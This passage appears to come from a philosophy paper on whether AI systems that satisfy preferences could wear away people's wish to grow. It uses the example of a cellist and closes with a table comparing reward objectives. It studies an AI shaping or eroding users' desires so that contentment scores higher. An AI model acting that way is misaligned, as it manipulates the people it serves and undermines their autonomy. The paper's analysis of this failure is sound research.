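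A defender who appeals to how people changed would have to assume a little more, namely that some ways of becoming content are better than others. The defender could then accept the cellist's giving up music after thinking it over, but object if the AI's service had simply worn the wish away.

The largest step is to say that growth is good for people. *The Desire Machine* presents a case that may push people towards such a view. Its imaginary machine, much like Zinke's, uses minor neurosurgery to make people desire everything that happens. They lose any motive to change anything and slide into "a pitiable lethargy". Their new desires may not follow coherently from their old ones, but an adult's desires don't follow coherently from those she had at five either, and someone with no desires at all is perfectly coherent.

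The paper proposes that satisfied desires count for more when their objects are more worth desiring. If so, getting what one wants is not all that matters. But what is worth desiring can differ between individuals, as dog food is worth desiring for a dog but not for a person, so the proposal need not mean that everyone should take up an instrument.

Other theories include growth more directly. Parfit mentions that an objective list theory might count developing one's abilities as good for people whether or not they want it. Ruan measures value by what something adds to people's lasting capability to flourish. An AI with a goal like this could support the cellist's growth after she stopped wanting it, and her second-order desires would help it work out what kind of growth suited her.

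But then the reply from second-order desires no longer serves its main purpose, which was to show that an AI could keep people growing without anyone deciding that growth was good for them. Defenders who accept that growth is good can explain what went wrong, but they no longer need the reply. If they instead reject every value beyond what people want at the time, they have to count contented stagnation as a success. The reply would then show only that a preference-satisfying AI wouldn't hold back people who still wanted to grow, which is a much weaker claim.

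A defender could settle for the middle position and object only when an AI causes the wish to fade. This seems to me the best option available, though it gives up some neutrality and won't satisfy anyone who thinks a contented, unchanging humanity would be a loss however it came about.

### Which objectives make the premises true

Step 2 is partly a claim about people, which no objective can make true, but the AI's objective affects whether it supplies the comfort. The table assumes that enough comfort would weaken the want, and compares the objectives studied by Carroll and colleagues with three others. The first evaluates the cellist's whole life by her latest preferences. The second, from Kanwal and Tran, is to improve a person's well-being, which they take to include objective aspects of flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. On the third, growth is good for people in itself. The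 argument's three premises hold most easily under real-time, final and myopic reward.

| Objective | Step 1: growth only because people want it | Step 2: the AI supplies the comfort | Step 3: nothing preserves the want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Yes | Yes, if contentment scores higher over the AI's horizon | Yes, if contentment scores higher |
| Final reward | Yes, as judged at the end | Yes, if contentment scores higher | Yes, if contentment scores higher |
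| Myopic reward | Yes | Yes, if she already enjoys comfort | Yes |
| Initial reward | No, her original wish still counts | Only if she enjoyed comfort at the start | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | No, it is enough that she would have wanted growth without the AI | Only if she would have enjoyed comfort without the AI | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | Yes | No, if comfort would change what she wants | No, the AI may not influence the want |
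| ParetoUD | Yes, and every possible version of her must accept the plan | Only if every version accepts the plan | Yes |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the preferences the designers pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Latest preferences about her whole life | Yes | Only by mistake, or where comfort outranks her wish | No, while she has a strong protective desire that the AI detects |
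| Kanwal and Tran's constrained well-being | No, flourishing counts too | Only within the limits on influence | No, though the limits may miss a slow change |
| A standard that values growth in itself | No | Only if other goods outweigh the lost growth | No, if the want helps people grow |
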